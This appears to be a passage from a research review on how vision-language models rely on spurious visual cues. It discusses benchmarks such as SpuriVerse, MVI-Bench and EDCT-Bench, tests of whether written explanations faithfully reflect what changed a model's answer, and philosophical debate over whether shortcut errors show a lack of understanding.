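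The counting results are harder to interpret. A model that always answered "2" would fail every test in this set because its answer would never fall. It would go from right to wrong when the true count dropped from two to one, and from wrong to right when it dropped from three to two. SAAA went from right to wrong in 31.66% of cases and from wrong to right in 25.38%, so it may simply have failed to detect that an object was missing. Adding edited pictures to its training data reduced its failure rate from 77.74% to 52.71%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary counting questions. Training on edited pictures hardly helped with irrelevant objects, where SAAA's rate of changed answers fell only from 7.53% to 7.09%.

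Newer models can also miss such changes. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for a small Qwen model on Vo and colleagues' altered images of animals and logos. Of the 138 pictures the model got right before the edit, it gave the same answer for 131 afterward.

### From 11,225 errors to 124 cues

Agarwal and colleagues removed whatever objects the software could remove, without checking which ones were likely to mislead a model. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with a strong model's mistakes and looked for the cue that caused each one.

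| Step | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| Take multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks | 55,911 |
| Keep those that GPT-4o answered incorrectly | 11,225 |
| Keep those where GPT-4o blamed a spurious correlation | 1,717 |
| Keep those where people agreed | 194 |
| Keep those where the cue lowered accuracy on generated pictures | 124 |

For each of the 194 candidates, GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the suspected cue and one without. In the researchers' example, a model shown a person holding an umbrella in visible sunshine says the weather is rainy. Both descriptions must therefore specify sunny weather, but only one includes an umbrella. The image generator Stable Diffusion made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched it.

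The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max the original question about all 20 pictures. They kept a candidate if at least one of these models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue:

accuracy without the cue − accuracy with the cue ≥ 30 points

The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the 124 original questions and the 1,240 generated pictures that include a cue. In one case, a model answers that someone walking with ski poles is skiing. In another, a nearby lake leads it to answer that a person is wet.

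Other cases fit the idea of a spurious correlation less clearly. The largest category, with 37.1% of the cues, is errors where the model focused on the most prominent thing in the picture, such as a figure jumping in the center, when the question was about someone sitting in the corner. The benchmark also includes a mannequin mistaken for a person and a scarf mistaken for a stuffed toy. These could simply be failures of recognition, with no learned association between a cue and an answer. Objects that often appear together, the category closest to the mined rules, make up 33.1%.

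### Scores on SpuriVerse

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original questions, on the generated pictures with a cue, and on 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks. These are some of the results in the final version of the paper:

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.94% | 50.34% | 85.05% |
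| o4-mini | 33.87% | 50.45% | 83.69% |
| GPT-4o | 17.26% | 47.21% | 82.18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.32% | 35.27% | 81.89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.65% | 41.21% | 76.69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.00% | 41.60% | 77.87% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 25.32% | 29.89% | 73.21% |
| *Random guess* | *40.70%* | *40.70%* | *40.70%* |

In the June 2025 preprint, Yang and colleagues reported o3's scores as 29.03%, 50.00% and 85.48%, close to the final figures. But Llama 3.2 11B's score on the generated pictures fell from 42.58% in the preprint to 29.89% in the final version, so differences of a few points between models deserve little weight.

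All 15 models did worse than chance on the original questions, partly because the researchers chose only questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o's score would therefore have been low whatever had caused its errors. It presumably scored 17.26% rather than zero because its answers vary from one run to the next. Other models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same questions. To find out how much the cues add to the difficulty, one could test o3 on GPT-4o's other 11,000 errors. If o3 also scored about 32% on those, the original questions would be no harder than the others GPT-4o gets wrong.

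The generated pictures are a fairer test, at least for o3 and the eleven other models that had no part in choosing them. Since o3 got only half of them right, the cues seem to mislead more than just the three models used for selection. The proper way to measure the cues' effect is to compare scores on these pictures with scores on the generated pictures that lack the cue, because both sets use the same questions and generator. The researchers used the pictures without the cue to select the 124 cues, but the main results table doesn't include any model's score on them. The 35-point gap between the pictures with the cue and the ordinary questions doesn't measure the effect, because the ordinary questions cover different subjects, vary in difficulty and come with the benchmarks' own pictures.

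### Weak points in the selection

GPT-4o first screened its own errors using a leading prompt, which described the error as "most likely due to spurious correlation" and asked for the two most likely cues. Two members of the research team then rejected 1,523 of its 1,717 suggestions, or 89%. This strictness makes the remaining cases more credible, but it also means that 124 out of 11,225 doesn't estimate how many of GPT-4o's errors come from shortcuts. Other annotators might have accepted a different set.

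Ten pictures with the cue and ten without are also a small sample. If a cue has no effect and a model is right half the time, the model will still score at least 30 percentage points higher without the cue in 13% of cases. With three such models, the chance that at least one passes the test is 35%, or 22% if each model is right 80% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent across models and pictures.

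By this estimate, 42 to 67 of the 194 candidates would have passed even if none of the cues had any effect. In fact 124 passed, so chance can't explain the whole benchmark. But even if every genuine cue passed, about 20 to 37 of the 124 would have passed by chance. Testing the selected cues on a new batch of pictures would remove most of these.

The two sets of pictures may also differ in more than the cue. Stable Diffusion made a new picture from a different sentence instead of editing the umbrella out of a finished one, so the people, the street and the light could all change. The generator was also trained on photographs, in which umbrellas often appear under gray skies, so it may have drawn duller weather whenever the description mentioned an umbrella. A model that answered "rainy" less often without the umbrella could then have been responding to the sky. The people who checked the pictures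 would have rejected an obviously overcast scene, but a slight difference in the light would be easy to miss.

### Warnings and further training

Yang and colleagues tried to correct the errors by changing the prompt. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on the original questions from 16.13% to 25.00%. They got better results by warning the model that the picture might contain misleading features and asking it to describe them, then answer without using them. This raised GPT-4o's score to 41.94% (52 correct answers, up from 20), while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 2 points. The same warning raised the scores of Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the original questions by about 14 points each, with no large change on ordinary ones.

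The researchers consider these gains moderate because the best result was still only 51.61%. A model could do well on SpuriVerse by rejecting whichever option looked most obvious, since that option is often wrong. If GPT-4o had done this every time, its accuracy on ordinary questions would have collapsed, but it fell only slightly.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers divided the 124 cues into groups for training, validation and testing, so that each model faced only unfamiliar cues in the final test. They repeated this with five different divisions. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

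| Fine-tuned on | Original questions | Generated pictures with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.20% | 41.92% | 81.20% |
| Original questions | 45.60% | 45.12% | 81.36% |
| Generated pictures with cue | 78.40% | 75.60% | 67.20% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.40% | 38.24% | 79.84% |
| Generated pictures with cue and ordinary questions | 64.80% | 64.64% | 74.48% |

Training on generated pictures more than doubled the score on original questions, to 78.40%, but lowered the score on ordinary ones by 14 points. Llama 3.2 11B rose from 41.60% to 80.00% on the original questions and fell almost 17 points on the ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn to ignore misleading cues in general, and that the loss shows how much they normally depend on shortcuts.

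The results also have a less favorable explanation. The model may have learned to avoid the answer a scene suggests, because every training example with a cue had a tempting wrong answer. This would raise accuracy on any unfamiliar cue in SpuriVerse but lower it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Some debiasing methods similarly gained points on VQA-CP by avoiding common answers. Testing the model on the generated pictures without cues could show which explanation is right. A model that has learned to look at the whole scene should still answer "sunny" when there is sun and no umbrella, while one that has learned to avoid the obvious answer should do worse.

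Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often cues mislead. If a share *d* of the questions contain a misleading cue, the change in overall accuracy is:

change = d × gain on misleading questions − (1 − d) × loss on ordinary questions

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gain of 43.2 points and the loss of 14.0 balance when *d* is about 24%. Below that share, the fine-tuned model gets fewer answers right overall. The warning to GPT-4o improves overall accuracy when *d* is above about 7%. The 124 confirmed cases are 0.2% of the questions the researchers started with. Even if the true share is many times higher, the fine-tuned model would probably do worse on the benchmarks the questions came from.

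A later method may avoid this loss. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) splits the training material in two. In its simplest version, one part shows only the object and the other shows only the background with the object masked out. The training loss is:

loss = loss on examples to retain + λ × loss on examples to forget

The first term rewards the model for still recognizing the object, and the second lowers its confidence that the object is there when it sees only the usual surroundings. The number λ sets the balance between them. The paper tests recent models, including Qwen3.5-9B, and finds that the method reduces false reports of objects while keeping overall performance the same or improving it in most settings. The paper does not use SpuriVerse, so its results don't show that the method would remove the trade-off there.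 The method also requires separating an object from its background, which is impossible when the question is about the season and the whole scene is the evidence.

### Testing the effect of the edit itself

An edit can change a model's answer by leaving a blur or a shadow behind. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, include controls for this. They paint an object out of a photograph but leave the things that usually accompany it. In an invented example, they might erase a keyboard from a desk, leave the mouse and monitor, and ask whether there is a keyboard. Then they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent, such as a zebra, in the same edited picture. A model's reliance on the scene is:

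reliance = error rate for the erased object − error rate for the unrelated object

Both questions are about the same picture, so any general tendency to say "yes" or general confusion caused by the editing should largely cancel out. The average reliance of 30 open models was 0.274, meaning they were about 27 percentage points more likely to be wrong about the erased object.

For two models, the researchers also made placebo edits to the test pictures, painting over patches of background about the size of an object. These edits moved the log-odds of "yes", log(p / (1 − p)), by 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object itself. The largest placebo effect would take a model from a 50% probability of "yes" to about 60%.

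Traces of the erased objects were a bigger problem. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 edited pictures. Without those 20, average reliance fell from 0.274 to 0.228, so imperfect erasing had inflated it by about a fifth, though the ranking of the models barely changed.

Hosseini and colleagues avoided editing traces by comparing real photographs. They found, for example, that a bird feeder could lead LLaVA to report a bird that wasn't there. But photographs with feeders also tend to show gardens, so this comparison isolates the cue less well than an edit does.

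Mohammad and Younis found that, across 18 models, those with higher reliance scores on edited pictures also tended to report absent objects more often in unedited COCO photographs. The rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. It rose to 0.89 when they dropped the 20 badly erased pictures. On a set of web photographs chosen to provoke such errors, it was 0.59, and a model's general tendency to answer "yes" was a better predictor, at 0.70.

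The edits were less useful for predicting how often models would be wrong. To forecast each model's error, the researchers multiplied its reliance on the cue by the share of misleading questions, then added its ordinary error. On COCO photographs where 80% of the questions were misleading, the average forecast was 37.0%, but the models were wrong only 7.8% of the time. Many questions that counted as misleading because of the scene were easy.

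Even so, the forecasts could help in choosing a model. In tests with predictions fixed in advance, the model chosen using the forecasts was wrong on 18.8% of questions from two other photo collections, compared with 30.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error. There was no clear difference on COCO. All these questions asked whether an object was present, so the results may not carry over to times or seasons.

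*MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with pictures that are likely to mislead a model, such as stools that look like mushrooms, and pairs each with a similar picture that lacks the misleading feature. The researchers made about three-quarters of these normal pictures by editing. Both pictures in each of the 624 pairs have the same question and correct answer. Since most of the edited pictures are normal ones, marks left by the editing would tend to lower scores on the normal pictures and make the measured effect of the misleading feature too small.

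GPT-5-Chat's accuracy fell from 90.00% to 61.00% on visual illusions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 86.54% to 54.81% on mirror reflections. All six commercial models lost more than a fifth of their overall accuracy. The size of these losses depends partly on how the pairs were selected, because Chen and colleagues discarded many of the pairs on which two small models had answered both questions correctly. Most of their categories involve lookalikes, reflections or objects that hide one another. The benchmark therefore shows that newer models are still easy to mislead, but it provides less evidence about associations between a cue and an answer.

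### Editing the evidence that a model cites

In all of these tests, researchers have to choose the cue. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) instead takes it from the model's own explanation. The model answers a question and explains its answer. A language model then picks out the visual details cited in the explanation, and an image editor changes one of them. In one case, a model attributed its answer to a racket's strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

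An answer that stays the same after the edit can still be right. A model that recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield can still call it a car after the headlights are removed, as long as its new explanation doesn't cite them. A second language model therefore judges whether the answer and the explanation both fit the edited picture.

The benchmark has 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the six models tested. After the first edit, its answer fitted the new picture in 71% of cases and its explanation in 61%. Over two successive edits, both were consistent in 60% of cases, compared with 44% to 57% for the other five.

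The scores depend on which model picks out the details and acts as judge. When GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B in both roles, Gemini's score dropped from 60% to 54%. The check on the edits was also loose, allowing changes to almost 30% of the pixels outside the target area. A model may fail, for example, because it named a detail it never used, or because it used the detail but misread the edited version. Ding and colleagues also caution that a pass doesn't prove that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

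Multiple-choice questions need an option that is correct after the edit. In one example from *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the question is "What is the woman pushing?" and the edit removes the stroller. With "none" among the options, Qwen3.5-9B correctly switched from "stroller" to "none". The study's main tests keep the original four options, so a model that detects the missing object may have no correct answer to choose.

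## What these errors show about understanding

A model that answers "10:10" for most clocks doesn't seem to understand clocks, and it is tempting to say the same about every shortcut. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The model got its answer from a cue that does not make the answer true.
2. A model that answers this way will be wrong when the cue and the truth come apart.
3. Anyone who understood the subject would be right in those cases.
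4. Therefore the model does not understand the subject.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but that depends heavily on the question. The argument is stronger for questions about clocks than for questions about seasons.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to slight movements his trainer made without realizing it. When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

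In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) produced the same pattern in a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures correctly while this arrangement held, but did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Position had predicted the label as well as shape did, so nothing in the training data favored shape.

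Their definition of a shortcut includes this kind of failure when conditions change, so the second premise is true of any model that uses one. Showing that a particular model uses a shortcut is harder.

A model's apparent understanding sometimes disappears entirely when the cue is removed. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how the language model BERT came close to human scores on a test of which statement fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right statement. When they changed the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about chance. VQA models' scores seldom fall that far. UpDown, for example, still answered about a third of VQA-CE's counterexamples correctly.

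Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain the result. They adapted this from a principle that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals. One of their examples, which comes from a personal communication rather than a published experiment, is of rats that seemed to tell colors apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. The principle is a sensible default, but it only means that anyone who claims the ability must provide the evidence. Showing that a model might be using a shortcut doesn't prove that it can't read the clock.

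### When the best answer is still a guess

Someone who understands seasons can still often misjudge the season in a photograph. Suppose 100 photographs show leafless trees and contain no other clue to the date, and 60 are from winter, 25 from fall and 15 from spring. The best single answer is "winter", which is wrong for 40 of them. A botanist would do no better, because the photographs don't contain the information needed to tell the seasons apart.

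People also judge the hour and season from light and leaves, and even TimeSpot's experts named the wrong season for about 13% of its photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, but that their accuracy falls much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. Since people and models both use such cues, the test of a model's understanding is whether it gives up a cue when the picture contains better evidence. Answering "winter" when daffodils are growing under the bare trees is evidence against understanding.

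A legible clock shows the time directly, so a person who can read one has no reason to answer "10:10" when the hands show 3:40. That error is much stronger evidence that a model lacks understanding than a wrong guess about the season from a bare tree, but only if the model could detect where the hands were.

### Failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

Psychologists distinguish what a person or animal knows (competence) from what it does in a particular test (performance). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which objects float. They seem to expect objects to fall and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

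Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) identifies three kinds of obstacle for language models. The test may demand an unrelated skill, the model may have too little computation available before it has to answer, or another process inside the model may interfere with the right one. The paper cites Hu and Frank's work on grammar as an example of the first. Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when the researchers asked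 them which sentence was better.

Obstacles like these could affect VQA too. TimeSpot's prompt required an hour even when the picture didn't show one, and in the pictures of animals with an extra leg, the remembered number of legs may have interfered with counting.

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tried to test models' perception separately from their reasoning. They colored in outline drawings of objects and shapes to varying degrees, from not at all to completely. Models had to state what share of an object must be red before they would call it red, and then name the color of the object in the picture. In a separate test, models estimated how much of the object was colored.

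GPT-5-mini estimated the colored share accurately but broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a usual color. In one case, it set a threshold of 50%, described an apple as mostly white, and still answered "red". Even when an object had no color, four of the five models named one in 15–25% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did.

Nemitz and colleagues judge people and models by different standards when they conclude that people follow their stated rules and models don't. People who stated a threshold beforehand gave an average of 60%, yet they began naming the color at about 33%. When half of an object was colored, only about 30% of their answers followed their stated rules. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate areas, but they never asked the participants to estimate any. The 10–20% overestimates they cite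 from other research are also too small to explain the whole gap. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this kind of mistake "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability.

Comparing objects with plain shapes avoids the problem. With the amount of color held equal, all five models followed their rules less often for objects with a usual color than for shapes. The difference ranged from 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32 for Qwen3.5-9B. People followed their rules about 2 points more often for the objects, which could be chance. Recognizing an apple therefore seems to bias a model's answer toward red, but not a person's. Poor estimates of the colored area can't explain the difference for GPT-5-mini.

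On Millière and Rathkopf's account, a model with a shortcut may have the relevant competence, but a strong default interferes with it. They describe networks that had learned a general method of addition but still gave wrong answers because memorized sums interfered. This weakens the claim that a model with a shortcut understands nothing. However, someone who asks what color an apple is may still get a wrong answer, because the default affects the answer whether or not the model has the competence.

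### What "understanding" means

Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are mental models of things and situations that include cause and effect. These models let people predict, explain and work out what would happen if something were different. Someone with a causal model of the seasons can infer that trees stay bare until spring, that July is winter in Argentina, and that a dead tree has no leaves in summer. None of these inferences follows from a rule that links bare trees to "fall".

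Mitchell and Krakauer think that language models lack most of this, but they leave open whether a vast system of correlations could produce equivalent abilities. They ask whether it would still make sense to call the correlations "spurious" if it did. They also cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, who split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a nontrivial sense.

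Other definitions make the question easier to test. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a subject by a set of questions, and understanding as the ability to answer them satisfactorily. A wrong answer about a clock is then itself a partial failure to understand clocks, whatever is happening inside the model. In *Large Language Models* (2023), van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues treat understanding as something people attribute to one another because it helps them predict behavior. By that standard, attributing an understanding of clocks to a model that usually answers "10:10" would be a mistake, because it would lead people to predict the model's answers badly.

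Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can be competent without using a human method, as long as its method works generally. A model that memorized every sum in its training data would not be competent at addition, but one that learned an unfamiliar and general procedure would be. Likewise, a model could be competent at telling the season from a feature of the light that no person uses, as long as that method worked generally.

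More recent work continues the disagreement. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that a simple model of how people communicate meaning cannot apply to language models as developers now build and train them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) returns to Mitchell and Krakauer's definition and notes that, on accounts of this kind, a system without satisfactory internal models of the world may lack understanding. Neither view follows from VQA errors alone. A pattern of errors can show which cue the model followed, but inferring what the model lacks also requires a definition of understanding.

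### Four tests on a photograph of leafless trees

Suppose a model is shown a photograph, taken in January, of leafless trees and snow in a northern park. When asked "What season is it?", the model answers "winter". It may have used the snow and the trees together, or it may follow a rule that bare branches mean winter. Four kinds of evidence can help distinguish between these explanations.

If 60% of the test photographs with bare trees are from winter, a model that answers "winter" whenever it detects bare trees scores 60% on those photographs. A model that scores 85% on them must be using something else too, but the score doesn't show what. It might be snow, coats or the wording of the questions.

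A model's answer should stay the same when an irrelevant cue changes. If a model answers "winter" for a photo and an editor then paints the wall in it orange, the answer should still be "winter". If it changes to "fall", the model is probably responding to autumn colors wherever they appear. A model that always answers "winter" would also pass this test, so only a failure is informative.

A model's answer should change when the relevant fact changes. If an editor replaces the snow in a winter photo with daffodils and adds buds to the branches, the answer should become "spring". A model that relies only on whether the trees have leaves will still answer "winter". But a model could pass this test with a second simple rule that links flowers to spring. A harder test turns the grass green and gives every tree leaves except a dead one in the foreground. The answer should then be "summer", and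 a model that relies on the bare tree in the foreground will get it wrong.

The researchers also ask for the month and the hemisphere. If each season lasts three whole months, only one season fits each combination of month and hemisphere, so random answers agree a quarter of the time. Agreement alone proves little, because a model that gives the same season, month and hemisphere for every image can have answers that always agree. Qwen2.5-VL-3B seems to have given fixed answers on TimeSpot.

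Checking whether answers agree reveals more when combined with an edit to the image. The editor adds a street sign that places the park in Ushuaia, at the southern tip of Argentina. The season should still be "winter", but the month should change from January to June, July or August. A model that has learned only that bare trees mean winter and winter means January will still answer "January".

| Version of the photograph | Guess from bare branches | Answer that uses the evidence |
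|---|---|---|
| Original | winter, January | winter, January |
| Orange wall | winter, January | winter, January |
| Daffodils and buds | winter, January | spring, April |
| One dead tree among green ones | winter, January | summer, July |
| Sign from Ushuaia | winter, January | winter, July |

The months in the last column are examples, since neighboring months would often be just as reasonable. The guess would get three out of five right if researchers scored the season in each version separately, but it would score zero if they gave credit only for getting all five right.

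When a model gives the wrong month, researchers should still check what it can see by asking it whether there are flowers in the picture and what the sign says. If it can't read the sign, the wrong month doesn't show whether it understands hemispheres. If it reads the sign, can say which hemisphere Ushuaia is in, and still answers "January", it is failing to use the information it has.

The model could pass all five without a causal model of the seasons, by learning a separate rule for each version. That explanation becomes less plausible as the researchers add variations unlikely to appear in training data, such as an indoor tree in a snowy city. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, success across enough of these would be good evidence of competence, even if the model reached its answers in a way no person would.

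A one-word answer about the original photograph can also hide good reasoning. Without the snow, a careful person might say that it is probably winter but could be late fall or early spring. Asking the model for probabilities, or reading them directly where possible, would show whether the evidence affects its confidence even when its answer stays the same.

### Whether written reasoning can settle the matter

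Asking the model why it answered "winter" would be much easier than asking it many similar questions. *Understanding Understanding* points out that an answer with an explanation in effect answers many similar questions that nobody asked. If a model writes that it is winter because of the snow, the explanation implies how it would answer if there were no snow. This helps only if the explanation matches what caused the answer.

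*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* checks for such a match in eight open models. The researchers removed one object from the picture in each of 5,307 cases and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

shift = ½ × sum over answers of |probability before − probability after|

For example, suppose removing the snow changes a model's probabilities from 80% winter, 15% fall and 5% spring to 50%, 35% and 15%. The shift is ½ × (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.30, although "winter" is still the top answer. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanations mentioned the object. The correlation would be zero if mentions were unrelated to the object's effect.

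| When the model explained itself | Average correlation on A-OKVQA | Average correlation on SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|
| After answering | 0.303 | 0.264 |
| Before answering | 0.200 | 0.129 |

All four averages are positive but weak. Surprisingly, explanations written before the answer did worse than those written after it for every model on both datasets, although only the earlier explanations could have influenced the answer.

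Some of this weakness may come from the editing. In a control with one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers ran 500 SNLI-VE pictures through the editor without removing anything. When the model reasoned before answering, its top answer still changed in 8.0% of cases, compared with 13.8% when the editor removed an object. When it answered first, the figures were 3.6% and 9.4%. Reasoning first made the answers less stable, which would lower the correlation even if the explanations were equally accurate.

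The same noise affects the cases where an answer changed and neither explanation mentioned the missing object. Based on the published scores, this apparently happened with Qwen3.5-9B in 8.1% of all SNLI-VE cases when it reasoned first and 4.0% when it answered first. Both figures are close to the rates at which editing alone changed the answer, so noise could account for most of the apparent omissions. The low correlations show that explanations are a poor guide to what changed the answer, but they don't measure how often a model leaves out the real cause.

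A model can also mention a misleading cue in its explanation and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) endorsed a wrong answer with marks in pictures or hints in questions. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without these cues. On 50 questions about the color of a polygon, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the endorsed wrong color 44 times when the cue was in the image, and 40 of those times its explanation didn't mention the cue. When the researchers also added a written hint for the same wrong color, the model chose it 49 times, but all but 6 of its explanations mentioned at least one of the cues.

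Of those 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the written hint and 8 mentioned the marks in the image. An explanation can thus mention one influence and omit another. The model may not have detected the marks as separate objects, and the researchers did not test whether it could identify them.

Asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues did not stop it from following them. On 40 of the polygon questions, wrong answers that mentioned no cue fell from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong color 39 times. Results for newer models depended on the task. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions comparing images and never mentioned them, but it followed none on 48 questions about recolored photographs. These samples are small, and a hint added to a question differs from an association learned in training, because a model that follows a hint may be deferring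 to the person who wrote it.

Another of their experiments tested whether the reasoning itself improves an answer. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B misleading cues on 50 recolored photographs, along with the reasoning it had written when there were no cues. It answered 30 correctly. It got 38 right when given only its earlier answer, and 1 right when given the reasoning with the answer removed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the stated answer. However, the edited reasoning was mostly general remarks about method, so specific observations about the picture might have helped more.

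An explanation is still useful as a prediction that researchers can test, as in EDCT-Bench. If a model writes that the park is in winter "because of the snow and the bare trees", removing the snow should at least lower its confidence. If the probabilities don't change, the snow played little part in the answer. Before EDCT-Bench, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) had already found substantial mismatches in a test of this kind on 120 examples.
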